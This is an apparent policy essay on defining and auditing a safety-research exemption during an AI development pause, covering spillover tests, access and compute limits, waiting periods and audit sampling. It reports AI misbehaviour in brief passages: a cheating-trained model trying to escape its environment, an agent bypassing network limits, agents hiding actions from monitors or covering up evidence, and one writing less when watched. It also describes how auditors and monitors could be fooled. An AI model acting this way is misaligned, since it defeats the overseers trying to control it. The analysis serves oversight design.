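A developer could get around a 1% limit on capability gains by dividing a project into ten parts that each raise capability by 0.5%, and together by about 5%. It could test the model on mathematics when the gain was in long programming tasks. It could also do work that does not itself change the model, such as writing software that lets researchers run twice as many experiments.

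Even an honest developer could not use the test to decide whether a project may start, because nobody knows a technique's effect until someone has tried it. The test also requires training a model with and without the new technique, which is a standard method of capability research. A developer that measured the spillover of every safety project would finish the pause knowing which of those techniques make models more capable.

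### Where the product goes

Under the product test, researchers could run almost any experiment on a new model, as long as they used nothing from it to build the next one. The rule would have to cover the model's weights, any training data it wrote or graded, and any training method the team developed with its help. This test depends less on judgement than the others, because weights, datasets and code are files that someone has to copy into the next training run.

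A developer could get around this rule by waiting, though. If a safety team uses a new model to write a dataset on the third day of a 14-day wait, the developer could add that dataset to a training run on the fifteenth day. The rule would have to specify whether the restriction ends with the wait or applies to the dataset permanently. Ideas are harder to restrict than files, because a researcher who has seen a method work can write it again from scratch, and one who has seen it fail can save colleagues the effort of trying it.

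A strict product test would also bar much of the most important alignment research, because a lot of alignment research is meant to change how the next model behaves. The history of preference training illustrates this problem.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare pairs of short video clips, instead of writing a formula for a good backflip. The team was partly concerned with safety, because people often cannot specify exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do harm.

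Developers later applied the method to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, released that November, and preference training became a standard step in making commercial models.

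Alignment researchers developed training on human preferences, one of the main techniques that made language models useful to the public. It made models safer in some ways, since people can prefer answers that refuse to help with a crime, but people also prefer answers that are correct and clever. Ren and colleagues describe arguments for and against the view that the technique therefore amounts to training for competence, and think such arguments settle little without measurement. Their figures suggest that raw ability accounts for much of what people prefer. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it.

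Whether preference training raises capability depends on how capability is measured. It probably adds little knowledge that the model did not already have from pre-training, so a test of text prediction would show almost no gain, but a test of how much work people get done with the model would show a large one. If a pause had begun in 2017 with an exemption based on purpose, preference training would have qualified. A strict product test would instead have kept it out of every later model.

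Developers face the same choice now. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to improve its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data so that its next model will be better aligned. Because both go directly into that model, a strict product test would count this work as capability research, even though the company gave it as one reason for the delay. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, Anthropic is also assessing whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. This review is safety research, and it may lead the company to approve a capability improvement.

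### Eight projects under the four tests

The table applies the tests to eight typical projects. "Yes" means the project would qualify as safety research. The answers are judgements, and many depend on details.

| Project | Purpose | Activity list | Effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability probe: a small detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the developer uses it to select training data |
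| Fix for reward hacking: retraining a model that cheats on programming tasks | Yes | Yes, if the list includes alignment training | Doubtful; the model may learn to do the tasks properly | No, if the next model gets the fix |
| Preference training | Yes, if the team describes it as alignment | Depends on the wording | No, if the test measures usefulness | No |
| AI-assisted oversight: a model that points out errors to human reviewers | Yes | Yes | Unclear; better reviewing can mean better training | Yes as a reviewing tool; no if it grades training tasks |
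| Capability evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes; testing does not change the model | Yes, unless the test tasks become training tasks |
| Red-teaming environment: a simulated network that an agent may try to escape | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone trains a model in it | Yes, unless someone trains the next model in it |
| Cheaper monitor: a less costly system for watching AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes on benchmarks, though it frees computing power | Yes |
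| Deliberately misaligned test model: a model trained to cheat so that researchers can study it | Yes | Only if the list allows training | Probably, on general ability | Yes, if its weights and data stay out of the next model |

All eight projects can pass the purpose test, so it does little to separate them. Most of the doubtful answers under effect and product arise because someone trains a model on what the project produced. For example, a capability evaluation is harmless until someone trains a model on its tasks. This suggests using a list to decide which projects may start, and also measuring the effect of anything a developer wants to put into the next model.

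That measurement would miss the more efficient monitor. At OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring, 100 units of inference take 120 units of compute in total. If a better monitor halved the overhead, the same machines could run about 9% more inference. The model would be no more capable, but the company would have more capacity for all its research, including capability research. Few people would want to forbid more efficient monitoring for that reason, because developers are more likely to monitor everything if monitoring takes little compute.

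The misaligned test model may qualify as safety research under all four tests, yet it could be the most dangerous project in the table. The model that Anthropic trained to cheat tried to break out of its test environment. A project with little spillover can still be dangerous, so even one that qualifies as safety research may need strict limits on how researchers run it.

### Where people disagree

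Some of the disagreement is about whether the two kinds of research can be separated at all. Nora Belrose called them almost inseparable. If she is right, no test will distinguish them well, and a developer can only allow both or stop both. Ren and colleagues think researchers can define safety as a set of goals that are measurably distinct from general capability, but that intuition is a poor guide to which goals those are. The low and negative correlations they found support the claim that such goals exist. It is harder to show that methods are distinct, because a method can come to serve purposes beyond its inventors' original goal, as preference training did.

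People also disagree about whether it is worse to block safety research or to let capability research through. Someone who thinks alignment research is badly behind will want a loose test, because a strict one would stop a fix for reward hacking to prevent a small gain in programming ability. Others will accept losing some good safety work because they think a few more months of fast progress could be catastrophic. Ren and colleagues offer a possible compromise called differential progress, in which a technique improves safety more than it improves everything else. A rule based on this idea could allow some capability gains in return for a large enough gain in safety. But regulators would need a common scale for the two kinds of gain, which nobody has, and a developer's own staff would tend to be optimistic about the safety gains.

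The answer also depends on the kind of pause. If a developer has stopped all training, it has no next model for now, so the product test restricts safety researchers very little until training resumes. If the developer has only slowed down, as Anthropic has, engineers are already preparing the next model. A strict product test would then mean training that model without the latest alignment work, which is hard to defend on safety grounds.

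### Ball's alternative: who controls development

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, would not restrict AI's use in research at all. He explained this view in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, after METR published its study of Anthropic. He thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" for two different things.

In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Ball considers this pattern normal in the history of technology and says that AI has followed it for years. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

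Ball opposes strong recursion and supports laws to ensure that people stay in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". He does not think the risks of weak recursion justify a ban on using AI to improve AI. The same ability in biology or chemistry that makes a model dangerous could also produce medicines and materials. All the frontier companies also rely on AI for safety work, such as monitoring agents, securing their systems or doing alignment research. He accepts that alignment and interpretability research can also improve capabilities, but his approach does not require anyone to separate them.

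METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers usually do the specifying, in pursuit of objectives that managers have set. Anthropic's own index is harder to interpret. Tech Trenches reports the company's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That could be weak recursion on a growing scale or the start of a move towards strong recursion, depending on how much the people supervising the work still decide.

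Amodei agrees with Ball that AI cannot yet build its successor without people, though he thinks it may be able to in the near future. He wants waiting periods before that happens, to keep the process from "accelerating out of control", as The Straits Times quotes him. Ball fears that such rules will treat a long-standing practice as something harmful. He compares this to the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. He would rely instead on embedded evaluators, strong security, audits and public disclosure of incidents.

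The main objection is that AI development could be too fast even if humans stay in control of it. Ball says that weak recursion could make models improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and that the most capable ones could become much riskier. Knowing that humans directed the acceleration will not reassure people who want a pause to give alignment research more time. Ball's employer would also gain from a rule that left its internal use of AI alone, although that does not make his argument wrong.

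His rule would also need a test, and "control" may be as easy to game as "purpose". If an AI proposes 500 experiments a day and one researcher must approve each of them, the researcher has less than a minute for each in an eight-hour day and will probably approve nearly all of them. The company could still truthfully report that a human had authorised every experiment. To find out whether people were in control, an assessor would have to look at how often they reject or change what the AI proposes, and whether they could explain the design of the next model without asking the AI.

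## Setting the limits of an exemption

Whoever grants an exemption has to decide which models researchers may use, who may use them, how much computing power they get, what tools and network access the models have, and how long the exemption lasts. Loose limits allow capability research or give a dangerous agent more opportunity to cause harm, while strict limits waste some of the time the pause provides for safety research. How strict each limit should be also depends on the others. For example, a large allowance of computing power is less worrying if the models running on it cannot reach the internet.

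### Which models

A strict rule would let safety researchers use only older models, apart from the few people who evaluate and repair the paused one. But a safety technique developed on an older model may not work on the paused model. If we assume that a technique has a 25% chance of failing each time models advance by a generation, one developed on the previous generation would have a 25% chance of failing on the paused model, and one developed three generations back would have a 58% chance. A short test on the paused model would show whether the technique works, so even a strict rule should allow such tests.

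The loosest rule would let researchers use the newest model for any safety work from the day its training ended, both as a research assistant and as an object of study. A middle setting would let them examine and retrain the newest model, but only older models could write the code and run the experiments. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that keeping a new model out of capability research slows a developer only a little, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind. If so, safety researchers would probably also lose little by using the previous model as their assistant, except on problems that only the new one can solve.

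The rule must also define a new model. Anthropic's waiting period applies to each model that advances the frontier, but a developer can improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them produced a new one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the increases in effective compute that developers set as triggers for repeating their safety evaluations. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. OpenAI set the trigger at a twofold increase, Anthropic at fourfold and Google DeepMind at sixfold. If effective compute grew sixteenfold, a waiting period with OpenAI's trigger would apply four times, and one with Google DeepMind's would apply once. With a low trigger, staff would spend time clearing models that barely differ from the last. The developer should measure growth from the last model that went through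 a wait. Otherwise, it could avoid every wait by keeping each increase just below the trigger.

### Which staff

A company can use ordinary login permissions to limit access to a model to a list of named people. A short list reduces the number of people who could steal the model or carry ideas from it to the capability teams, but it may leave too few people to do the research.

The people best qualified to join a safety team are often capability researchers. Anthropic had already moved dozens of staff from its training and inference teams, and Mathur reports that the next group of more than 100 includes some senior technical team leaders. They know how to train models, which alignment work requires, but they could use almost anything they learned on the safety team when they returned to their old jobs. A strict rule would keep anyone who had used the new model out of capability research until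 the model's waiting period ended, or longer. That would be a small burden over 14 days, but in a pause of a year or more, good researchers might refuse to join on those terms.

Capability researchers who are not on the list also need something to do. Otherwise they may continue small experiments that don't involve training a frontier model, or leave for a competitor that has not paused.

Some people would rather give much of the safety research to outsiders. They argue that a frontier developer's staff work in a culture built around larger models and stand to gain enormously when development resumes. Others reply that these staff have the most experience with the strongest models, and so the best chance of solving urgent problems in a short pause. Outsiders could work on the developer's machines so that the weights stay where they are, but the developer would then control what they could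 do.

A list of exempt people does not limit how much work they do, because one person can start hundreds of AI agents. To limit the amount of work, the exemption needs a cap on computing power.

### How much computing power

A small allowance would cover a lot of safety research, including most interpretability work and searches like the one by Chen and colleagues, which retrained small models. It would probably not cover experiments on how a frontier model changes during extensive reinforcement learning, or tests that follow many agents for days.

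A proposal at the other extreme would have a paused developer spend more than half its computing power on safety and move more than half its capability researchers to useful safety projects. The reasoning is that a pause will probably be short and is worth little unless researchers make real progress. A sudden jump from about 2% to 50% would be chaotic, so the company would also raise safety's share above 10% as it approaches the point of pausing, and plan for the change every day. OpenAI did not keep its 2023 promise of 20% for its Superalignment team, which suggests that a developer would need a binding commitment to reach 50%.

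Half of a frontier developer's computing power is probably enough to train another frontier model. If the rule limited only the share of computing power that could go to safety research, a developer could use all of it on one large run and describe the run as alignment research. Limiting the size of each run as well would prevent this, but it would also block the occasional safety experiment that has to be large.

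Companies could use computing power that safety researchers cannot use well to serve more customers with existing models. This would bring in revenue, which makes a pause easier for a company to bear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that if automated research passes a dangerous threshold, governments should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer and spreading the benefits of existing AI faster, though they are not certain that slowing AI is worth the downsides.

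In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, rather than blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Regulators would still have to decide whether safety research counts towards the cap. If it does, it competes with capability research for the same machines, but if it is exempt, developers gain by calling more of their work safety research.

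### Matching the effort to the lead

How much effort a developer can put into safety depends on how much time it has and what it is willing to give up. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a series of plans, each requiring less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive, while AI advances slowly under control |
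| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused |
| C | The leading company, by using up its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI |
| D | Almost nobody | Little | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
| E | Nobody | None | Almost none; people work on raising political will instead |

A handoff here means letting AI systems take over safety work from people. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his own judgements, but it is plausible that the risk rises from Plan A to Plan E, since the later plans involve less time and effort. He thinks people should focus mainly on improving Plans C and D.

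The plans need different exemptions. Under Plan A, researchers could spend a month getting approval for an experiment and lose less than 1% of the available time, so strict limits would delay their work little. Under Plan C, the same month could use up half of the lead. Under Plan D, the company has not really paused, and the safety team mainly struggles to get any computing power. Plan C also needs the right company to be ahead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible developer leads and that its leadership will make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

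Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a hypothetical developer, Magma, to keep scaling its capabilities aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up software research and development, for example by more than three times. Before then, Magma would spend most of its safety resources on preparation: warning others about the risks, preparing to have AI do safety research, and arranging extreme security. Afterwards, it might choose a long coordinated pause. Anthropic's speedup is about 1.7 times by METR's figures, well short of that level. A developer following this plan would not need a large exemption yet, but it would need to build the secure machines and approval process for one.

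### Tools and network access

Researchers can give a model increasing amounts of access:

1. It answers questions in text.
2. It runs code on machines with no network connection.
3. It also reads from a local library of research papers and software.
4. It reaches chosen websites or company systems through a gateway that records every request.
5. It has open access to the internet.

Each step makes more research possible and gives an agent another way to escape. A model limited to text can suggest experiments but not run them, which removes most of its value as a worker. The third level should be enough for much automated alignment research, since agents mainly need papers, code, processors and a place to share results. Engineers would have to keep the library up to date, and agents would have to wait for any missing software.

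The fourth level needs more caution than its description suggests, because an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions in September. Very few safety projects need the fifth level. Researchers can use a simulated network even to test whether an agent will attack outside systems.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a way to control such steps for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or refuse any expansion of a system's permissions. It would also limit the authority that AI systems could have in research, and oversight would become stricter as AI sped up the work. A private developer could start every exempt project at the second level and require the team to apply for more permissions. If approval took a week, though, a project would lose half of a 14-day waiting period. The board could avoid some of this delay by approving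 standard experiments before training ends.

According to Mathur, Anthropic plans to move more of its research onto restricted clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. An exemption could require all work with a paused model to be done on such clusters, with a review before any data or code leaves. This would slow researchers down. Monitoring also uses computing power, so unless the exemption counts it separately, a safety team would have an incentive to monitor its agents less.

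### How long the pause can last

Estimates of the American lead that a pause can use up vary. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese developers save time by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have shown to work. They can copy less from a model that its developer keeps in-house for safety research than from one it releases.

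ChinaTalk argues that the United States could restrict its companies' computing power or their use of AI in research and still stay ahead, though it would lose a good part of its lead. A company that pauses alone has a smaller margin. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

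Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. An exemption written for a six-week pause would not suit that plan, because over many years people would find gaps in the rules, staff would move between teams, and today's "newest model" would become an ordinary tool. A long exemption should therefore expire periodically unless renewed, although frequent renewals would discourage projects that need a year or more.

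### What a waiting period prevents

A waiting period limits how often a new model can help build its successor. Even if nothing else took time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year (365 ÷ 14), a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4.

The real number is far lower, because training and testing a model can take months. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, or about one every 41 days, and not all of them may have advanced the frontier. If each model had to wait for the one before it, adding 14 days to every cycle would reduce the rate from about nine a year to between six and seven, and adding 60 days would reduce it to between three and four. These estimates overstate the slowdown, because training runs overlap and researchers keep working with older models during the wait.

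A better estimate counts only the extra help the new model would have given. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the developer loses as much research as it would do in 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days without AI. At the new speed, it could make that up in about 1.3 days. If the new model made research three times as fast as it would be without AI, the loss would take 4.7 days to make up after a 14-day wait and 20 days after a 60-day one. So the wait delays research only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and more when the jumps are large, which is when a runaway loop is most likely.

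Two estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model agree in direction. Lifland estimated the delay before AI could fully automate AI research, and before it could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay before superintelligence.

| Wait | Most generations a year | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
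|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 6 to 4 | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are similar partly because they come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland says his are medians of very wide ranges. He also assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only new frontier models might achieve less. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants a longer wait but thinks even 14 days is useful, partly as practice. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though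 he thinks this is slightly too low.

Barring a new model, for an initial period, from helping to build its successor would matter most if AI could design and train a better model in days. The limits of 26, 6 or 4 generations a year would then start to slow development. They apply only when each model helps to build the next.

During the 14 days, safety researchers' agents could run seven 48-hour searches for better training methods, one after another. A test that follows an agent for a week could run only twice, so 14 days would be too short to find a slow failure, fix it and test the fix. A 60- to 90-day wait would leave time for that.

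### A simple calculation

A rough formula shows how the limits of an exemption combine. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

safety progress = T × s × a

leaked capability progress = T × s × a × l

T is the length of the pause in months, s is the share of the developer's research effort that goes into exempt work, and a is how many times faster AI makes research. l is the spillover fraction, or how much capability progress comes with each unit of safety progress. The results are in months of full effort, meaning the work the developer's whole research organisation would do in a month without AI.

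With T = 6, s = 0.3, a = 2 and l = 0.2, safety research advances by 3.6 months and capability research by 0.72 months. If the developer does not pause and spends 10% of its effort on safety, safety research advances by 1.2 months in the same period. The other 90% produces 10.8 months of capability progress, and spillover adds another 0.24 months.

| Six months, a = 2 | Safety progress | Capability progress |
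|---|---|---|
| No pause, 10% on safety | 1.2 | 10.8, before spillover |
| Pause, 30% exempt, l = 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Pause, 30% exempt, l = 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Pause, 30% exempt, l = 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Pause, 50% exempt, l = 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The table uses a = 2, rounded up from METR's finding of 1.7, as summarised by The Straits Times. Using 1.7 would lower every figure in the table by 15% and leave the comparisons unchanged.

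At l = 1, an hour of safety research advances capability as much as an hour spent on capability directly. Even then, the paused developer makes only a third as much capability progress as one that did not pause, because 70% of its research effort has stopped or moved to work such as serving customers. The assumption that this effort really leaves research matters more than the exact value of l. If the developer secretly keeps another 10% of its effort on capability research and calls it safety, it gains 1.2 months of capability progress, more than the 0.72 months that leak from all the honest safety work at l = 0.2.

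Better models and tools raise a, and more staff and computing power raise s, but both increase safety progress and leakage in the same proportion. To get more safety progress for each unit of leaked capability, the developer has to choose projects with less spillover. A developer with a shorter lead also has to devote a larger share of its effort to safety. Making 3.6 months of safety progress at a = 2 takes 20% of its effort for nine months, or 90% for two. These are the two ends of Greenblatt's Plan C, and few companies would be willing to move 90% of their research to safety.

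The formula assumes that doubling effort doubles progress, which is doubtful because newly transferred researchers need time to learn and the best projects probably get staff first. If progress grew with the square root of effort, raising the share from 10% to 30% would increase safety progress from 1.2 months to about 2.1, not 3.6. The formula also ignores work that people have to do in sequence.

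Spillover probably rises with the share too. The first projects might be interpretability and red-teaming, while later ones, run by former capability researchers, might be closer to ordinary training research. If l were 0.1 for the first tenth of the company's effort, 0.2 for the second and 0.6 for the third, the total leak would be 1.08 months. The value of a probably also differs between the two kinds of work. Capability research has more reliable scores for AI to improve, so each month of leaked work could be worth more than the formula gives.

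Leaked progress can also build on itself. A better training method makes the next model a better researcher, which raises *a* for all later work, so one discovery could matter more than months of ordinary spillover. The six-month limit does not account for preparation during the pause, either. Researchers who cannot run experiments can still plan them, and the company may keep buying chips, so it could quickly make up part of the lost 10.8 months when the pause ends.

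## Checking that the exemption is kept

During a six-month pause, a developer that secretly kept a tenth of its research effort on capability work could advance capabilities more than all of its honest safety research would as a side effect. Whoever grants an exemption therefore needs a way to find hidden work. A developer can record which jobs ran, when, on which model and for which project. Auditors can then spend their time judging why the jobs were run, which no machine can record.

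### Records of exempt work

The basic record is a register of projects. Before a team gets the restricted model, it files about a page stating its question, why an older model would not be enough, how much computing power and which tools it needs, what it will produce and where that product may go. The team has to file this first because it could otherwise fit the description to whatever the project turned out to do. The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's catch with its targets only because Japan had set the targets beforehand.

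The developer then ties computing jobs to the register. Researchers at a frontier developer submit their experiments to a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns chips to them. The scheduler can reject any job that uses the restricted model but has no registered project number. The number links the job's chip-hours, and the person or AI agent that started it, to a stated purpose.

Staff write the tags, so the developer also needs a log that staff cannot write to. If the weights of the restricted model sit behind a single gateway, the gateway can record every job that loads the weights or sends the model a prompt. A simple program can then find any job that has no project in the register, which is either a breach or a clerical error. This works only if no other copies of the weights exist, which is one more reason to keep a paused model on restricted clusters. The gateway should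 also record which datasets and code leave an exempt project, so that auditors can look for them in the next training run.

AI agents may interfere with the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (Soni and Mehraj) describes an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The log of exempt work should therefore be stored where agents cannot alter it, and an outside evaluator should hold a copy.

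Logs also don't record conversations. If a researcher tells a friend on the pre-training team which experiment worked, only a colleague is likely to notice. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a whistleblower programme through which staff can report breaches to an internal audit team, an ethics board or a regulator. Staff will use it only if they expect to keep their jobs. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could discourage others from talking to outsiders. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic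 risks or violations of the law, but a breach of a company's voluntary waiting period might not count as either.

Finally, the developer should publish how many exempt projects and jobs it ran, what share of its research computing they used, how many jobs the auditors examined, and how many breaches they found. These figures would not help rivals much. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an exemption covers 3% of a company's research or 60%.

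### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the following four years. The promise went wrong partly because nobody outside the company could measure how much compute the work received. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, that the team had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Jan Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

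The pledge was also vague. It could have meant 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 stock of computing power in each of the four years, or 20% spread over all four, which is 5% a year. Because the amount was based on the July 2023 stock, it would have shrunk as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, even 20% a year would have been only 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

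The pledge set a minimum for safety research, while an exemption needs a maximum. Both require a unit, a period, a total to measure against and someone outside the management chain to do the counting. OpenAI gave a period of four years, but it did not publish the total or name anyone independent to do the counting. The public learned of the shortfall ten months after the pledge, from people willing to talk to a journalist.

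### How many jobs to examine

A developer may run thousands of exempt jobs, far more than auditors can read, so they have to take a sample. Let p be the share of exempt jobs that are really capability work, r the chance that an auditor who examines such a job recognises it, and n the number of jobs in a random sample. Then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of the jobs are capability work. Auditors who check a sample of 150 jobs and always recognise capability work have a 95% chance of catching at least one such job (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If they recognise only half of the capability jobs they check, the chance falls to 78% (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰).

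| Share of capability jobs that auditors recognise | Chance of catching one in 150 jobs | Jobs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 149 |
| Half | 78% | 299 |
| A quarter | 53% | 598 |
| A tenth | 26% | 1,497 |

An audit can find no capability work even when many exempt jobs involve it. If perfect auditors find none in a random sample of 150 exempt jobs, they can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about 2% of all exempt jobs. Out of 10,000 exempt jobs, nearly 200 could still be capability work. If the auditors recognise only half of the capability jobs they examine, the number could be nearly 400.

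The work is also slow. At two hours a job, auditing 150 jobs takes 300 hours and auditing 299 takes 598. Six evaluators working normal weeks have 480 hours in a 14-day waiting period, so they could finish the smaller audit but not the larger one. Much of the checking would have to happen after the waiting period, too late to prevent any breach it found, though it could still deter later ones.

Auditors should give larger jobs a higher chance of selection, because jobs differ enormously in size. If a company hid one large training run among 10,000 small experiments, a random sample of 150 jobs would have a 1.5% chance of including it. If that run used a tenth of the exempt computing power, a random sample of 150 chip-hours would almost certainly include some of it. A simpler rule with much the same effect is to examine every job above a certain size and sample the rest.

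### Disguised labels and AI-run projects

The formula assumes that auditors have an independent chance of recognising each capability job. That is reasonable for careless labelling, where some jobs are obvious and others are not, but wrong for deliberate disguise, because a team with a convincing cover story will use it for all of its jobs. If the auditors have a 50% chance of seeing through the story, the chance of catching the team is about half of 95%, or 48%, and no sample can raise it above 50%. Better auditors, or a tip from a colleague, would help far more than a larger sample.

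A developer could also label capability work as ordinary product engineering, which Anthropic's 14-day rule seems to allow. Auditors would miss this work if they sampled only the jobs labelled as safety research, so they need to sample from the gateway's log of everything that used the model.

Auditing a random sample of jobs is less likely to uncover capability work when AI agents run the projects, because agents start so many jobs. Suppose 200 of 10,000 exempt jobs are capability work, and safety researchers then set agents to run another 90,000 small, genuine safety experiments. The 200 are now 0.2% of the total, and the chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one falls from 95% to 26%, so even perfect auditors would usually find none. This can happen without anyone intending it. Auditors should therefore check projects as well as jobs, since 100,000 jobs may belong to only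 100 projects. If two of those projects are disguised capability work, examining 30 at random gives a 51% chance of including at least one, so the auditors would do better to look briefly at all 100.

An agent may also drift from the project its team registered. A team could honestly register a project to make a model admit uncertainty, and its agent could discover that a general improvement to the training code raises the score most. The register would still accurately describe the project as the team understood it, so auditors would have to read the record of what the agent did.

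Agents make checking easier in one respect, because they usually write down more than people do. For example, the short papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote before seeing any results were close to a register entry for each attempt. However, Astra wrote down much less after testers told it that someone was reading.

Other AI models could read all the jobs before people examine any. Suppose a model recognises half of the disguised capability jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If 200 of 10,000 jobs were disguised, it would flag about 100 real breaches and 98 honest jobs. Examining those would be a much better use of people's time than examining 150 jobs picked at random. This only works if the reviewing model neither shares the blind spots of the agents it reviews nor cooperates with them. An evaluator would be wise to use another developer's model, and to keep examining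 a small random sample of jobs to check it.

### Who decides disputed cases

Even good auditors will flag honest work, and some projects serve both safety and capability research, so someone has to decide which of these projects qualify for the exemption. Anthropic currently decides for itself which of its research counts as safety and which as capability. A company's own safety staff know the work best, but they answer to executives who want to build the next model.

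Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can choose members of the company's board. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports but did not request one for the August report. The trustees could hear appeals about exempt projects, but a body that meets occasionally would be too slow to give the first ruling.

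An embedded evaluator, as Amodei has suggested, seems the best available choice to make the first ruling, since the evaluator is already on site and can read the code. The role would put some strain on the evaluator, who depends on the company's goodwill for access and would be telling its researchers which experiments they may run. Under a legal waiting period, the responsible government agency could hear appeals.

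The rule should also specify whether a disputed job may run before the ruling. If it may, a capability experiment could finish first. If it may not, a two-day dispute uses up a seventh of an honest safety team's 14-day wait. I expect most disputes to concern a few kinds of project, such as fixes for reward hacking, so a developer and its evaluator could settle many of them before training ends.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

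The United States has paused some virology research before, with formal exemptions. In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories that summer, the White House announced that the government would stop new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a virus new abilities. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The government also asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily.

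The head of the agency funding a study could exempt the study by determining that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By the time it ended in December 2017, the NIH had let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some MERS researchers had argued that they needed to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments.

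Nearly half of the projects got an exemption, which could mean that the NIH was lenient or that the original pause was too broad. Either way, the system had features that AI companies lack. A named official made each decision, projects had to be necessary and not just belong to an exempt category, and anyone could count the exemptions. Its main flaw was that the agency that funded the work also decided whether it could continue.

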